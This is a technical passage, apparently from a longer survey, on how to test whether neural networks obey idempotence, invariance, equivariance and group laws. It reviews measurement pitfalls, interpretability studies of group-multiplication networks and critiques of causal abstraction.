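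If the tokens stay the same and decoding is deterministic, the decoded audio stays the same too. Yi and colleagues reserve the term "audio idempotence" for a much stronger property, D(E(x)) = x for every sound x, where E is the encoder and D the decoder. This property would make the codec lossless and f the identity map.

An exactly idempotent operation can lose that property when its output is rounded for storage. Suppose a decoder sets a pixel to 100.4 and the encoder switches to a different symbol below 100.2. Saving the image with whole-number pixel values changes 100.4 to 100, which changes the symbol. To prevent this, Haim and Shocher (2026), in *Your Codec, Your Generator*, have the decoder search for a saved image that encodes to the same symbols. With this search, several existing image codecs returned exactly the same image through 50 rounds in every reported test with 8-bit storage.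 If the search can't reproduce the original symbols, it may return an image that encodes to different ones. The compressed file then changes once, in the second round, while the image stays the same throughout. Anyone claiming that such a codec is idempotent therefore has to specify whether the file or the image is supposed to stay fixed.

*Neuromodulated Constrained Autoencoders for Context-Dependent Manifold Learning* (Adriaens, Bainier and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference guaranteed idempotence makes for autoencoders of physical systems. In a constrained autoencoder, the encoder E exactly undoes the decoder D, so E(D(c)) = c for every code c. This is because each pair of encoder and decoder layers has weight matrices that cancel out, activation functions that are inverses, and a shared bias. The full map P(x) = D(E(x)) is therefore idempotent, since P(P(x)) = D(E(D(E(x))))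 = D(E(x)) = P(x).

The researchers wanted the autoencoder to adapt to a context, such as the lengths of a pendulum's links. In their design, the context adjusts only the activation functions and biases, in the same way on both sides, which preserves the guarantee. They compared it with networks that receive the context as an extra input. The table shows how far the output moved at each step of repeated application, averaged over ten training runs. Lorenz96 is a standard mathematical model of chaotic behaviour, here with 36 variables.

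| System | Network | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | constrained, new design | 0.000012 | 0.000012 | 0.000012 | 0.000012 |
| Pendulum | unconstrained, context as input | 0.159 | 0.146 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Pendulum | constrained, context as input | 0.27 | 0.31 | 34 | 120,000 |
| Lorenz96 | constrained, new design | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
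| Lorenz96 | unconstrained, context as input | 0.81 | 1.24 | 2.25 | 8.65 |
| Lorenz96 | constrained, context as input | 1.68 | 8.45 | 171 | 4,220 |

The new design's tiny errors are probably due to rounding. Constrained layers alone were not enough to ensure idempotence. When the context is an extra input, each pass combines the reconstructed state with the original context. The encoder then no longer receives exactly what the decoder produced, so the proof no longer applies.

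On the pendulum, the constrained network with context as input looked stable for five steps and then exploded, so a test of only five applications can miss a failure. But the average across runs was 120,000 with a standard deviation of 360,000, which is what one exploding run and nine stable ones would produce. Results for each run would show whether the failure is typical or rare. The unconstrained network's steps shrank slightly, but 15 steps of about 0.14 could still move the output by about 2 if they were all in the same direction.

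Idempotence did not guarantee accuracy in these experiments either. On Lorenz96, a constrained autoencoder without context had a one-step error of about 0.00001, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary autoencoder. But the constrained autoencoder's average error in reconstructing the system's state was higher, at 0.468 compared with 0.177.

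## Testing symmetry under transformations of the input

Invariance and equivariance concern one input at a time, so there is no operation table to check. The test instead compares two runs of the same network, one on an input x and one on a transformed copy gx, where g may be a quarter turn, a shift or a reordering of a list. Invariance requires

f(gx) = f(x).

Equivariance requires

f(gx) = g′f(x).

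Here g′ is a transformation of outputs that may depend on g but not on x. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, describe invariance as the special case in which g has no effect on the output. When the output does change, g′ need not resemble g. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, give the example of a network whose output shifts sideways when the image rotates.

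### Running the test

1. Choose the transformations. Leave out the one that does nothing, since it passes automatically, and inputs whose correct answer changes. An upside-down 9, for example, is a 6.
2. State g′, or state that the claim allows any g′ of a certain kind.
3. Choose a distance, and measure how far f(gx) is from g′f(x).
4. Divide the average by the average distance between outputs for unrelated inputs from the same distribution.
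5. Run the same test on an untrained network.
6. Repeat the test on unfamiliar inputs, with a new baseline calculated from those inputs.

A small change in the transformations tested can change the result. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) compares image classifiers by how often they predict the same class after a random shift. One design kept its prediction for 100% of whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% of half-pixel shifts. For the paper's own design, the figures were 99.5% and 99.4%, respectively.

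The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. Cosine similarity is 0 for the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), but adding 10 to every entry raises it to about 0.995. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, found this effect in a trained network, where layers with larger average activations tended to get higher scores. They therefore used Pearson correlation, which subtracts each vector's mean before comparing them.

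### How a nearly constant network can win

Suppose two networks each return one number per image, and we test them on three images, first upright and then after a quarter turn.

| | Useful network | Nearly constant network |
|---|---|---|
| Upright outputs | 10, 20, 30 | 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 |
| Outputs after the turn | 11, 19, 31 | 5.1, 5.0, 5.1 |
| Average change | 1 | 0.1 |
| Change as a share of average output | 5% | 2% |
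| Average distance between unrelated images | 13.3 | 0.133 |
| Change as a share of that distance | 7.5% | 75% |

The nearly constant network barely distinguishes turning an image from replacing it with a different one, because turning moves its output three-quarters as far. In the useful network, turning an image has a small effect compared with replacing it. Measured by raw change alone, though, the nearly constant network looks ten times as invariant. Dividing the change by the size of the output doesn't solve this problem, because a large constant part makes any change look small. An exactly constant network gives 0/0 in the last row, so the tester should report that its outputs have no spread.

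In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of baseline to a small model that answers questions about images. Shifting an image moved the model's internal vector 4.1% as far as switching to an unrelated image did, rotating it moved the vector 8.8% as far, and writing a different answer across it 77.7% as far. These vectors came from answers the model wrote freely, so different wording may account for part of the movement.

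### Why random weights can look invariant

Four years before the experiments on group tables, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, proposed a family of measures for any group of transformations. To measure invariance, they average the outputs for all transformed copies of x and call the result f̂(x). They then calculate

(1/M) × the average of |f(gx) − f̂(x)| over all inputs x and transformations g,

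where M is the average distance between the vectors for different inputs. Zero means perfect invariance. Dividing by M removes the effect of the vectors' scale, which also made the associativity loss hard to interpret.

They applied the measure to the internal vectors just before the final classification layer. For the class probabilities, they instead used a distance designed for probability distributions and did not divide by M. The transformations were rotations by multiples of 45°, and the training images were handwritten digits, excluding 9s. They compared ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated digits, networks with rotation symmetry built in, and ordinary networks with random weights.

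The random networks were much less invariant than both kinds of trained network in their internal vectors, but far more invariant than either in their class probabilities. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that this is because untrained networks are insensitive to their input. If a network gives each of the nine digits a probability of about 11% whatever the image shows, rotating the image can hardly change its output.

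A trained network can be insensitive to inputs far from its training data. The researchers also tested their digit networks on noisy digits, characters from other alphabets and grayscale photographs. They conclude that invariance learned from rotated digits carries over to mildly unfamiliar images, but that apparent invariance on very different images could be insensitivity. A digit classifier may respond to all photographs in nearly the same way, rotated or not. To guard against this when testing the internal vectors, they calculated M from the unfamiliar images themselves, because an M calculated from digits could be much larger and make a tight cluster of photographs look invariant.

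Normalization can also change the ranking of two useful networks. Measured by cosine similarity, the networks with built-in symmetry kept rotated copies of an image closer together than the ordinary networks did. The ordinary networks scored better after normalization because they spread different images further apart. Both distances are therefore worth reporting along with their ratio.

### When the assumed output change is wrong

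Testing a hidden layer for equivariance requires choosing g′ for that layer. Kvinge and colleagues assumed that when the image rotates, each channel (one of the image-like grids that a convolutional layer produces) rotates in the same way. By this measure, ordinary networks hardly became more equivariant during training. A network that also reorders its channels when the image rotates would fail this test even if it were exactly equivariant.

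One of their own examples shows how this can happen. The function (x + y)/2 doesn't change when x and y are swapped. A network could compute it with a first layer that sends (x, y) to (2x, y) and a second that sends (a, b) to (a + 2b)/4. Swapping the inputs changes the hidden vector from (2x, y) to (2y, x), whereas swapping the entries of the hidden vector gives (y, 2x). The first layer therefore fails the equivariance test if we assume that g′ is a swap. But it is exactly equivariant if g′ sends (a, b) to (2b, a/2), because that map turns (2x, y) into (2y, x) for every x and y.

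Kvinge and colleagues wrote that a measure would be particularly valuable if it didn't require specifying the hidden transformation g′. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, October 2026) proposed two such measures. Both use the fact that if f is equivariant and g′ is reversible, f(x) and f(gx) determine each other exactly.

The first measure is normalized mutual information, which is 1 if each of two quantities determines the other and 0 if they are independent. A score below 1 rules out equivariance for every reversible g′. The researchers tested it on all 65,536 black-and-white images of 4 × 4 pixels, using two standard image filters and reducing the outputs to a few hundred distinct values. The Laplacian filter, which treats all four directions alike, scored 1 for every quarter turn. The Sobel-X filter, which detects brightness changes from left to right,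 scored 0.195 for quarter turns but 1 for half turns. A half turn reverses the sign of the filter's output, so a test that checked only for a rotated output would record a large error.

Mutual information is impractical for real vectors, so the second measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It calculates the similarity between every pair of inputs from their vectors, does the same for the transformed inputs, and compares the two patterns, with a score of 1 if they are identical. If g′ preserves distances and angles, as rotations, reflections and reorderings of coordinates do, exact equivariance guarantees a score of 1.

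Schlesinger and colleagues compared CKA with the local equivariance error from *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022). The local error measures how quickly the output departs from the expected change as a transformation, such as a rotation, begins. The table shows results for networks that process sets of points in the plane. Lower scores mean more equivariance. The last column shows how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input.

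| Network | Local error | 1 − CKA | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 0.9999 | 0.000000 | 5.92 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.3702 | 0.008651 | 5.92 |
| Ordinary, trained without rotation | 0.6413 | 0.042468 | 6.10 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.2518 | 0.460116 | 0.0083 |

The local error ranks the untrained network first and the exactly equivariant network last. The untrained network is more than 700 times less sensitive than the others, so its output barely changes when the points rotate. For this comparison, the researchers divided the local error by the size of the output. As in the worked example, this doesn't penalize a nearly constant network.

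The value 0.9999 probably comes from assuming that the output should stay still. The map that returns a point in the plane unchanged is exactly equivariant, because its output rotates with the input. But the output's speed, measured per radian of rotation, equals its distance from the centre, which is also its size, so dividing the speed by the size gives exactly 1.

The error therefore comes from assuming the wrong g′. Gruver and colleagues define their measure for any specified g′, and the right one would give an error of 0. The new result also leaves largely intact their main finding that, among the 410 image classifiers they tested, more accurate models tended to be more equivariant. Assuming invariance was reasonable for those classifiers because class scores should not change when an object shifts slightly.

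Schlesinger and colleagues note that neither measure can prove equivariance, since a score of 1 is only consistent with it. For continuous groups, they sample only 16 rotations. They also report that CKA can miss lost information. When they discarded part of a feature map, the true equivariance error rose by 62%, from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at about 0.999.

CKA can also be low for an equivariant network if g′ stretches some directions more than others. In the two-layer example, g′ doubles one entry and halves the other. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount, the first layer's CKA is 8/17, or about 0.47, although the layer is exactly equivariant.

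### What a free output transformation gives up

If any g′ is allowed, the claim says only that inputs with the same output still have matching outputs after the transformation. This resembles the congruence condition for class labels. It excludes a network that returns only the brightness of the top-left pixel, because two images can agree there and differ after a quarter turn. But a network that never gives two inputs the same output passes automatically. One can always recover x from f(x), transform it and apply f again, so

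g′ = f g f⁻¹

satisfies the equation whatever the network has learned. This is transport of structure again, applied to a transformation instead of an operation.

Quiroga and colleagues note that convolutional networks are approximately invertible, so an approximate g′ very likely exists. The 4 × 4 images show how this affects mutual information. With no filter, every image has a different output, and the mutual information between the original and rotated images is 16 bits, the maximum. The score was still 16 bits when Schlesinger and colleagues paired the images at random. A high score is therefore informative only if randomly paired outputs score much lower.

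Restricting g′ makes the claim stronger but increases the risk of a false failure.

| Allowed output change | Exactly equivariant networks that fail |
|---|---|
| None (invariance) | those whose output moves with the input |
| The rotation applied to the image | those that also reorder or mix channels |
| Any change that preserves distances and angles | those that stretch some directions more than others |
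| Any reversible change | none |

The equivariance score in *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) allows information to move between positions in the image. It stayed above 0.85 when Lin and colleagues shifted, scaled or rotated a layer's activations, and it was near 0 for random activations. But Schlesinger and colleagues found that the score drops for exactly equivariant networks whose channels mix during a rotation.

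The choice also affects what researchers conclude about ordinary networks. Kvinge and colleagues compared each channel only with itself and found little learned equivariance in hidden layers. Bruintjes and colleagues compared each channel with whichever channel matched it best after rotation. They found much more equivariance than invariance in early and middle layers, and concluded that networks learn rotated versions of the same feature in different channels. But the best of 20 matches will usually score higher than a single match even among unrelated channels, so chance may explain part of the difference. Schlesinger and colleagues found that training on rotated data raised the final layer's CKA on most tasks, but not on colouring grayscale images.

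A tester who does not want to specify g′ in advance can treat it like the Linearizer's invertible networks. The tester can fit g′ on some inputs, restricting it to a simple family such as linear maps, then freeze it and test it on other inputs.

### Comparing only the predicted class

As in tests of algebraic laws, matching class labels can hide large differences in the scores. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compares a network trained on digits in four orientations with one that has the symmetry built in. Their accuracies were close, at 94.0% and 94.6%, but rotation changed the first network's raw class scores by 98.6 on average (half the squared distance between the scores before and after rotation) and left the second's unchanged. The first network's invariance also deteriorated quickly as the digits were gradually blended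 with pictures of clothing.

Adding a penalty for changes in the scores reduced the error from 98.6 to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. Moskalev and colleagues found that such penalties made the networks less sensitive to every kind of input change, including changes that matter. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this general loss of sensitivity.

Chance agreement between labels also affects this test. If a detector outputs "no" for 95% of images, its outputs for two unrelated images differ only 9.5% of the time. A rotation that changes 5% of its outputs therefore has more than half the effect of substituting an unrelated image.

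The result also depends on whether the tester counts transformed copies or original inputs. Wani and colleagues tested about eight shifts per image. The answer changed for 6.2% of the shifted copies, but 16.8% of the images had at least one change. If the changes were independent, about 40% of images would have one, so the changes must be concentrated in certain images. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) uses the stricter count for questions about sets, treating a model as consistent only if it gives the same answer for every ordering of the elements. Llama3.3-70B correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains the character sequence "East", but got it wrong when Spades came before Clubs.

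When the options in a multiple-choice question move, the predicted letter should change with them, so the tester has to compare the chosen options, not the letters. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found that shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's. A preference for certain positions or letters can't be the only explanation, because 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers still changed when the researchers kept the leading candidates in place and shuffled only the options to which the model gave very low probabilities.

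A model can also give invariant answers without invariant internal vectors. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 language models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2 and asked for G(F(3)). Each list appeared in 50 orders, all with the same correct answer. Tao measured the distance between the average internal vectors for different orders, relative to the variation between problems. More accurate models tended to separate the orders more clearly, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three versions of the task. In the third version, the evidence was inconclusive after controlling for model size, and none of the results show that separating the orders improves accuracy. But a test that required invariant internal vectors would have tended to rank the more accurate models lower.

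## Whether the network uses the law or only obeys it

A correct look-up table for addition modulo 5 obeys the commutative law even though it stores 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as separate entries, so a network's answers alone can't show that it uses the law.

Changing one of a system's answers can show whether it uses a law or only obeys it. Suppose we change the table's entry for 3 + 4 from 2 to 1. The table still gives 2 for 4 + 3, so it no longer obeys the commutative law. Suppose a network instead answers 4 + 3 by finding its answer for 3 + 4 and copying it. After the same change, it gives 1 for both. Both systems obeyed the law before the change, but only the network used it. A network can also use a law that its target operation violates, if it copies the answer for the swapped pair even when order matters.

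Researchers test whether a network uses a law by designing inputs that favour one strategy, by changing the network's activations and observing the output, or by deriving guarantees about the output from the weights. Finding information in the activations, as the subgroup probes described earlier do, doesn't show that later layers use that information.

### Symbols that change their meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, prevented a network from relying on a stored table. They trained small transformers on sequences of 200 facts such as "kb = i", each giving the product of two group elements. The 16 symbols for the elements get new meanings in every sequence, so k may be the identity in one and a reflection in the next, and the network has to work out each product from the earlier facts. The training groups were the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and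 the dihedral groups of the triangle, square and pentagon. A sequence could mix several groups, each with its own symbols.

The network could still copy about 90% of products from an earlier fact when given 200 facts, compared with 45% when given 50. But when the researchers removed every earlier occurrence of both the queried product and its mirror image, their main network was still almost always right. It did equally well on three eight-element groups that were absent from training.

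They then built five test sets, each containing the facts that one strategy requires. The query in the table is always x\*y, written xy, and its answer is z.

| Strategy | Facts that lead to the answer | 5 facts | 50 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | xy = z | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | yx = z | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| Identity element | xw = w, so x is the identity element and xy = y | 94% | 99% | 98% |
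| Cancellation | facts that rule out every answer except z | 57% | 97% | 76% |
| Associative composition | gf = x, fy = h and gh = z, so xy = (gf)y = g(fy) = gh = z | 65% | 60.2% | 40% |

Cancellation works because each element appears only once in every row and column of a group table. Suppose we want to find 3 + 4 modulo 5, and we know that 3 + 0 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 4 = 1. The first three sums are in the same row as 3 + 4 and the last is in the same column, so the answer can't be 3, 4, 0 or 1 and must be 2.

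These scores show which facts are enough for the network to answer correctly, but a correct answer may still come from another strategy. The last three test sets exclude both kinds of copying, but the facts in an associative test may rule out some wrong answers. If they leave two candidates, guessing between them is right half the time, so a score of 60.2% is weak evidence that the network chains facts together.

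The associative score also varied widely between networks. Todd and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of layers, attention heads and internal dimensions. Among those that answered at least 93% of ordinary queries correctly with copying excluded, associative scores ranged from 51.6% to 87.5%. High accuracy on group products is therefore weak evidence that a network can apply associativity.

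The researchers also wrote each strategy as a program and counted the random queries it could solve. With copying excluded, the identity rule solved 28.7% of queries, cancellation another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%, averaged over sequences of different lengths. The network solved 87.3%. The first two programs together solved only 67.8%, so the network must have solved at least 19.5% of queries in some other way. Associativity could explain much of this, but the network could also have ruled out most of the candidates and guessed among the rest.

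Structures that lack some of the group laws help separate the strategies. A quasigroup table contains each element once in every row and column, but the operation need not be associative. A magma is a set with a binary operation that need not obey any laws. With copying excluded, the network was almost perfect on semigroups once it had enough facts, reached at most 50% on quasigroups, and scored near zero on magmas. But it reached 100% with around 50 facts on quasigroup queries that cancellation could settle, so it had learned a form of cancellation that does not depend on associativity.

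The semigroup score may not show that the network uses associativity, even though that is the only law a semigroup must obey. Semigroup tables can be very repetitive. For example, one returns 0 for every pair, and a network could do well on it by predicting the most common result. A fairer comparison would use non-associative tables that are just as repetitive.

### The head that copies the swapped answer

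Todd and colleagues used activation patching to locate the copying mechanism. They ran the network on a sequence that allowed copying and recorded the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between positions. Then they ran it on a sequence that did not allow copying, substituted the recorded output, and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose.

One head raised this probability by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. When the first sequence contained only the mirror image of the queried product, the same head had an effect of 0.48, and no other head had a strong effect. The network therefore uses one head for both kinds of copying. That head attends to the exact fact if it is available and otherwise to its mirror image.

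The dihedral groups show that the head does this whether or not the group is commutative. In 97% of sequences that contained the swapped fact but not the exact one, the symbol it promoted most was also the one it attended to most. That symbol was the right answer only 32.5% of the time. Copying without checking whether the elements commute would give a similar figure, since 33% to 57% of pairs of different elements commute, depending on the group.

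This is direct evidence, from cases where the commutative law fails, that a component uses the law. A network that stored each product separately would not systematically promote the swapped answer. Yet the network as a whole scored 98% on commutative copying. If that test contained dihedral groups in their usual proportion, other components must often have outweighed the head's contribution. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the head uses commutativity, but not the claim that the network treats every group as commutative.

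The identity rule relies on two heads. One raises the scores of both symbols in the query. The other, which is also the copying head, lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts show to be the identity element, leaving the other symbol with the higher score. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separates queries with an identity element from the rest. When they shifted the activations along this direction for 5,000 queries without an identity element, the network answered with one of the two queried symbols 99.2% of the time.

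Inserting a false fact also controlled which symbol the network chose. When the false fact made the left symbol look like the identity element, the network returned the right symbol in 96.1% of cases. When it made the right symbol look like the identity, the network returned the left one in 79.6%. The network was then applying the rule e\*x = x to an element that was not e. This is much stronger evidence than high accuracy on true identity facts, because the network gave the specific wrong answer that follows from applying the rule to the false fact.

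### Matrices or cosets

If symbols keep the same meaning throughout training, a network can store information about each element in its weights. Researchers have examined the internals of many such networks and still disagree about how they work. The main test case is the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The network trained on it has one hidden layer and uses separate vectors for the left and right inputs.

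Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(x) to each element x so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(x\*y). It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer to get ρ(a\*b).
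3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(a\*b) by ρ(c⁻¹) and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the character, is the candidate's score.

If c is the right answer, the product in the last step is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible character. For example, in addition modulo 5, let ρ(x) be a rotation by x times 72°. The score for 3 + 4 is then 2 for the candidate 2, about 0.62 for 1 and 3, and about −1.62 for 0 and 4.

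In their main network, Chughtai and colleagues found only two irreducible representations, the sign and the standard representation. The sign is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 output scores. Replacing the network's scores with this approximation reduced the prediction error, or loss, by 70%.

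They also looked for ρ(a\*b) in the hidden layer. In the neurons tied to the standard representation, it accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest depended on a alone or b alone. But when they removed ρ(a\*b), the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.79 that a network would get by giving all 120 elements equal probability. They found the same pattern in seven groups and two architectures, although networks trained from different random starting weights often learned different representations.

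Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. A coset is the set formed by multiplying every member of a subgroup by a fixed element. For example, the permutations in this group that move the object in position 1 to position 3 form a coset.

To illustrate their mechanism, suppose there are five cups with a ball under the first. The first shuffle moves the ball to position p, and the second moves whatever is at position q to position 5. The ball ends up at position 5 exactly when p = q. A neuron can test this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions, adding the number for p and subtracting the number for q. The result is 0 only if p = q. Since the activation function sets negative values to 0, the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect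 the cases where the result is negative. The 25 combinations of starting and final positions together identify the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In a typical network, 104 of the 128 hidden neurons responded almost identically to all members of the same coset, and variation within cosets was less than one hundred-thousandth of the total. Searching all 156 subgroups for the best fit, as they did, would turn up some weak patterns by chance, but chance can't explain such precise ones. When they removed the neurons for which no subgroup reduced the variation, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

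They found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except for the sign of a permutation. But their account also predicts the output scores that Chughtai and colleagues had found. For the standard representation, the character in the last step equals the number of objects that a\*b and c put in the same position, minus 1. A candidate that puts three objects in the right position therefore scores 2, and the correct answer scores 4. A network that multiplies matrices and one that counts matching positions can produce the same scores, so the scores alone can't show which method a network uses.

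Stander and colleagues therefore also intervened on the networks. Reversing the sign of the left inputs' contribution destroyed accuracy, while reversing the signs of both the left and right contributions preserved it, as their account predicts. Replacing the activation function with the absolute value reduced the loss, which they considered strong evidence against the matrix account.

Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity element, so a mechanism based on cosets is impossible. The accuracies below are averages over 128 networks for each task.

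| Change to the network | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right input vectors | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left vectors | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use the absolute value as activation function | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value also reduced the loss in both cases. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them does little to confirm it, because networks with a different mechanism pass them too. Swapping the input vectors is an unreliable test of commutativity. Addition modulo 53 is commutative, but the swap ruins the network's performance because the weights that follow are fitted to a different encoding on each side.

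### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues think that both accounts describe real features of individual neurons, but that neither fully explains how the neurons work together. The matrix account doesn't explain how a simple activation function multiplies matrices. The coset account specifies when a neuron's input should be zero but not its other values, which also affect the answer.

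In their own account, the matrices of a representation rearrange a small set of vectors. The standard representation has five, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space, one for each object. The matrix of a permutation rearranges these vectors just as the permutation rearranges the objects. Each pair of vectors has at least one neuron of its own, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. This explains both earlier observations. Each neuron belongs to one representation, and it responds equally to all permutations that send a given vector to the same place. Those permutations form a coset.

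The account also explains why networks learn one variant of the standard representation much less often than the standard representation itself, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The variant has the same dimension, but its matrices for odd permutations have the opposite sign. Its smallest set contains ten vectors instead of five, so its circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues tested the account by turning it into a proof of accuracy for each of 100 networks they trained on permutations of five objects. For each network, a program builds an idealized copy that follows the account exactly. For each pair of permutations, the program then calculates the copy's lead, which is the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. It also calculates a limit on how much smaller the real network's lead could be. If the copy's lead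 is 10 and the real network's lead is at most 6 smaller, the real network must be right on that pair. If it could be 12 smaller, the real network might be wrong, so the program counts the pair as unproven.

The account makes this fast because the idealized copy's score for a candidate z depends only on x⁻¹\*z\*y⁻¹. When z is the right answer, x\*y, this product is the identity element for every x and y. The lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and one run of the idealized copy is enough to find it. With a look-up table, a verifier would have to read every entry, because a correct entry for one pair doesn't imply that any other entry is correct. A short proof of this kind is therefore evidence that the group laws are part of the mechanism.

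| Basis of the proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Sets of vectors, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Sets of vectors, the 55 networks that fit the account | 91.7% | not given separately |
| Cosets | 0% | not given |

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, so by the bound derived earlier, associativity holds for at least 80% of triples in those networks. For about half of the networks, the proven accuracy was 0%, although their true accuracy was close to 100%. Many of these departed from the account in identifiable ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors, and others used inconsistent weights across the pairs. The account did not fit 48% of the networks for permutations of four objects and 78% of those for the 60 even permutations of five.

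The coset account could still be true despite its 0% result. Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They also report that they could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. They think interventions are better for refuting an explanation and proofs are better for supporting one. The evidence so far favours their account for about half of the networks trained on permutations of five objects, and the rest remain unexplained.

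### A theory of how the neurons specialize

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, a more recent paper, explains why irreducible representations appear. It proves that, for any finite group and almost any random starting weights, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. The matrix of coefficients that describes the neuron's weights in that representation also shrinks to rank one, so all its rows are multiples of the same row. Wu and colleagues had observed this structure in trained networks.

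For commutative groups, the paper calculates the scores from a large collection of such neurons. Apart from a constant, the right answer x\*y gets 2 units, and x\*x and y\*y get 1 unit each. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the answer 2 gets 2 units, while 1 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 4 + 4) get 1 each. Swapping x and y leaves this formula unchanged, so the idealized network is commutative in its scores as well as its answers, even though it uses separate vectors for the two inputs.

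The theorem covers a simplified form of training in which the network squares its hidden values instead of setting negative ones to zero. The network trains on the complete operation table, so the result doesn't address generalization to unseen pairs. The proof also replaces the usual loss with an approximation that is accurate while all scores are close to zero. The paper bounds the difference between exact and approximate training over any fixed period, but the specialization result describes the long-run behavior of the approximate version. The theorem supports the claim that neurons specialize in representations, but it doesn't imply that they respond equally to all members of a coset, because a rank-one neuron need not do so.

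### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a general framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher specifies the algorithm's intermediate variables, hypothesizes where the network stores them, and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers modulo 5. It could compute s = x + y and then s + z, or t = y + z and then x + t. Because addition is associative, both methods give the same answer for all 125 triples, so testing inputs and outputs can't show which one the network uses. An interchange intervention can show this by running the network on (1, 2, 4) with the stored intermediate value replaced by the one from a run on (3, 3, 0).

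- If the network computes x + y first, the replacement changes s from 3 to 1, and the output should be 1 + 4 = 0.
- If it computes y + z first, the replacement changes t from 1 to 3, and the output should be 1 + 3 = 4.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A look-up table for triples would have no intermediate value to replace.

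Networks rarely store a variable in a single neuron, so the researcher looks for an alignment map. This is an invertible function that turns the activations into new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. The intervention replaces only the coordinates that hold the variable, then applies the inverse map to get ordinary activations back.

Todd and colleagues used a linear version of this method to study cancellation. They trained a 16-dimensional part of the last layer's attention output to represent the set of symbols in the queried group, then transplanted it from one sequence into another. If the account is right, the network should start from the first sequence's set and remove the answers ruled out in the second. Its output matched this prediction 99.8% of the time. They also found a part that represents the eliminated answers.

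### When any network matches any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) object that the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complex the alignment map can be. They prove that, without such a limit, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations in the hidden layers.

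The sum of three numbers shows roughly how this can happen. If the activations differ for all 125 triples, a flexible map can identify the triple, compute x + y itself and put the result in the coordinate for s. After an intervention, the inverse map can return activations that produce the required output. A map can do the same for y + z, so the test would confirm both methods of adding, though the network might use neither. The map itself carries out the algorithm, much as a freely chosen bijection can make any four classes into a group.

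Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem also arises in practice. On a task that requires picking the right name to complete a sentence, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy when the maps were non-linear. Small trained Pythia models that can't do the task also matched the algorithm. On a simpler task, which asks whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation of equality, random networks scored above 80%. Earlier work on that task had found that the first layer was easier to match than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

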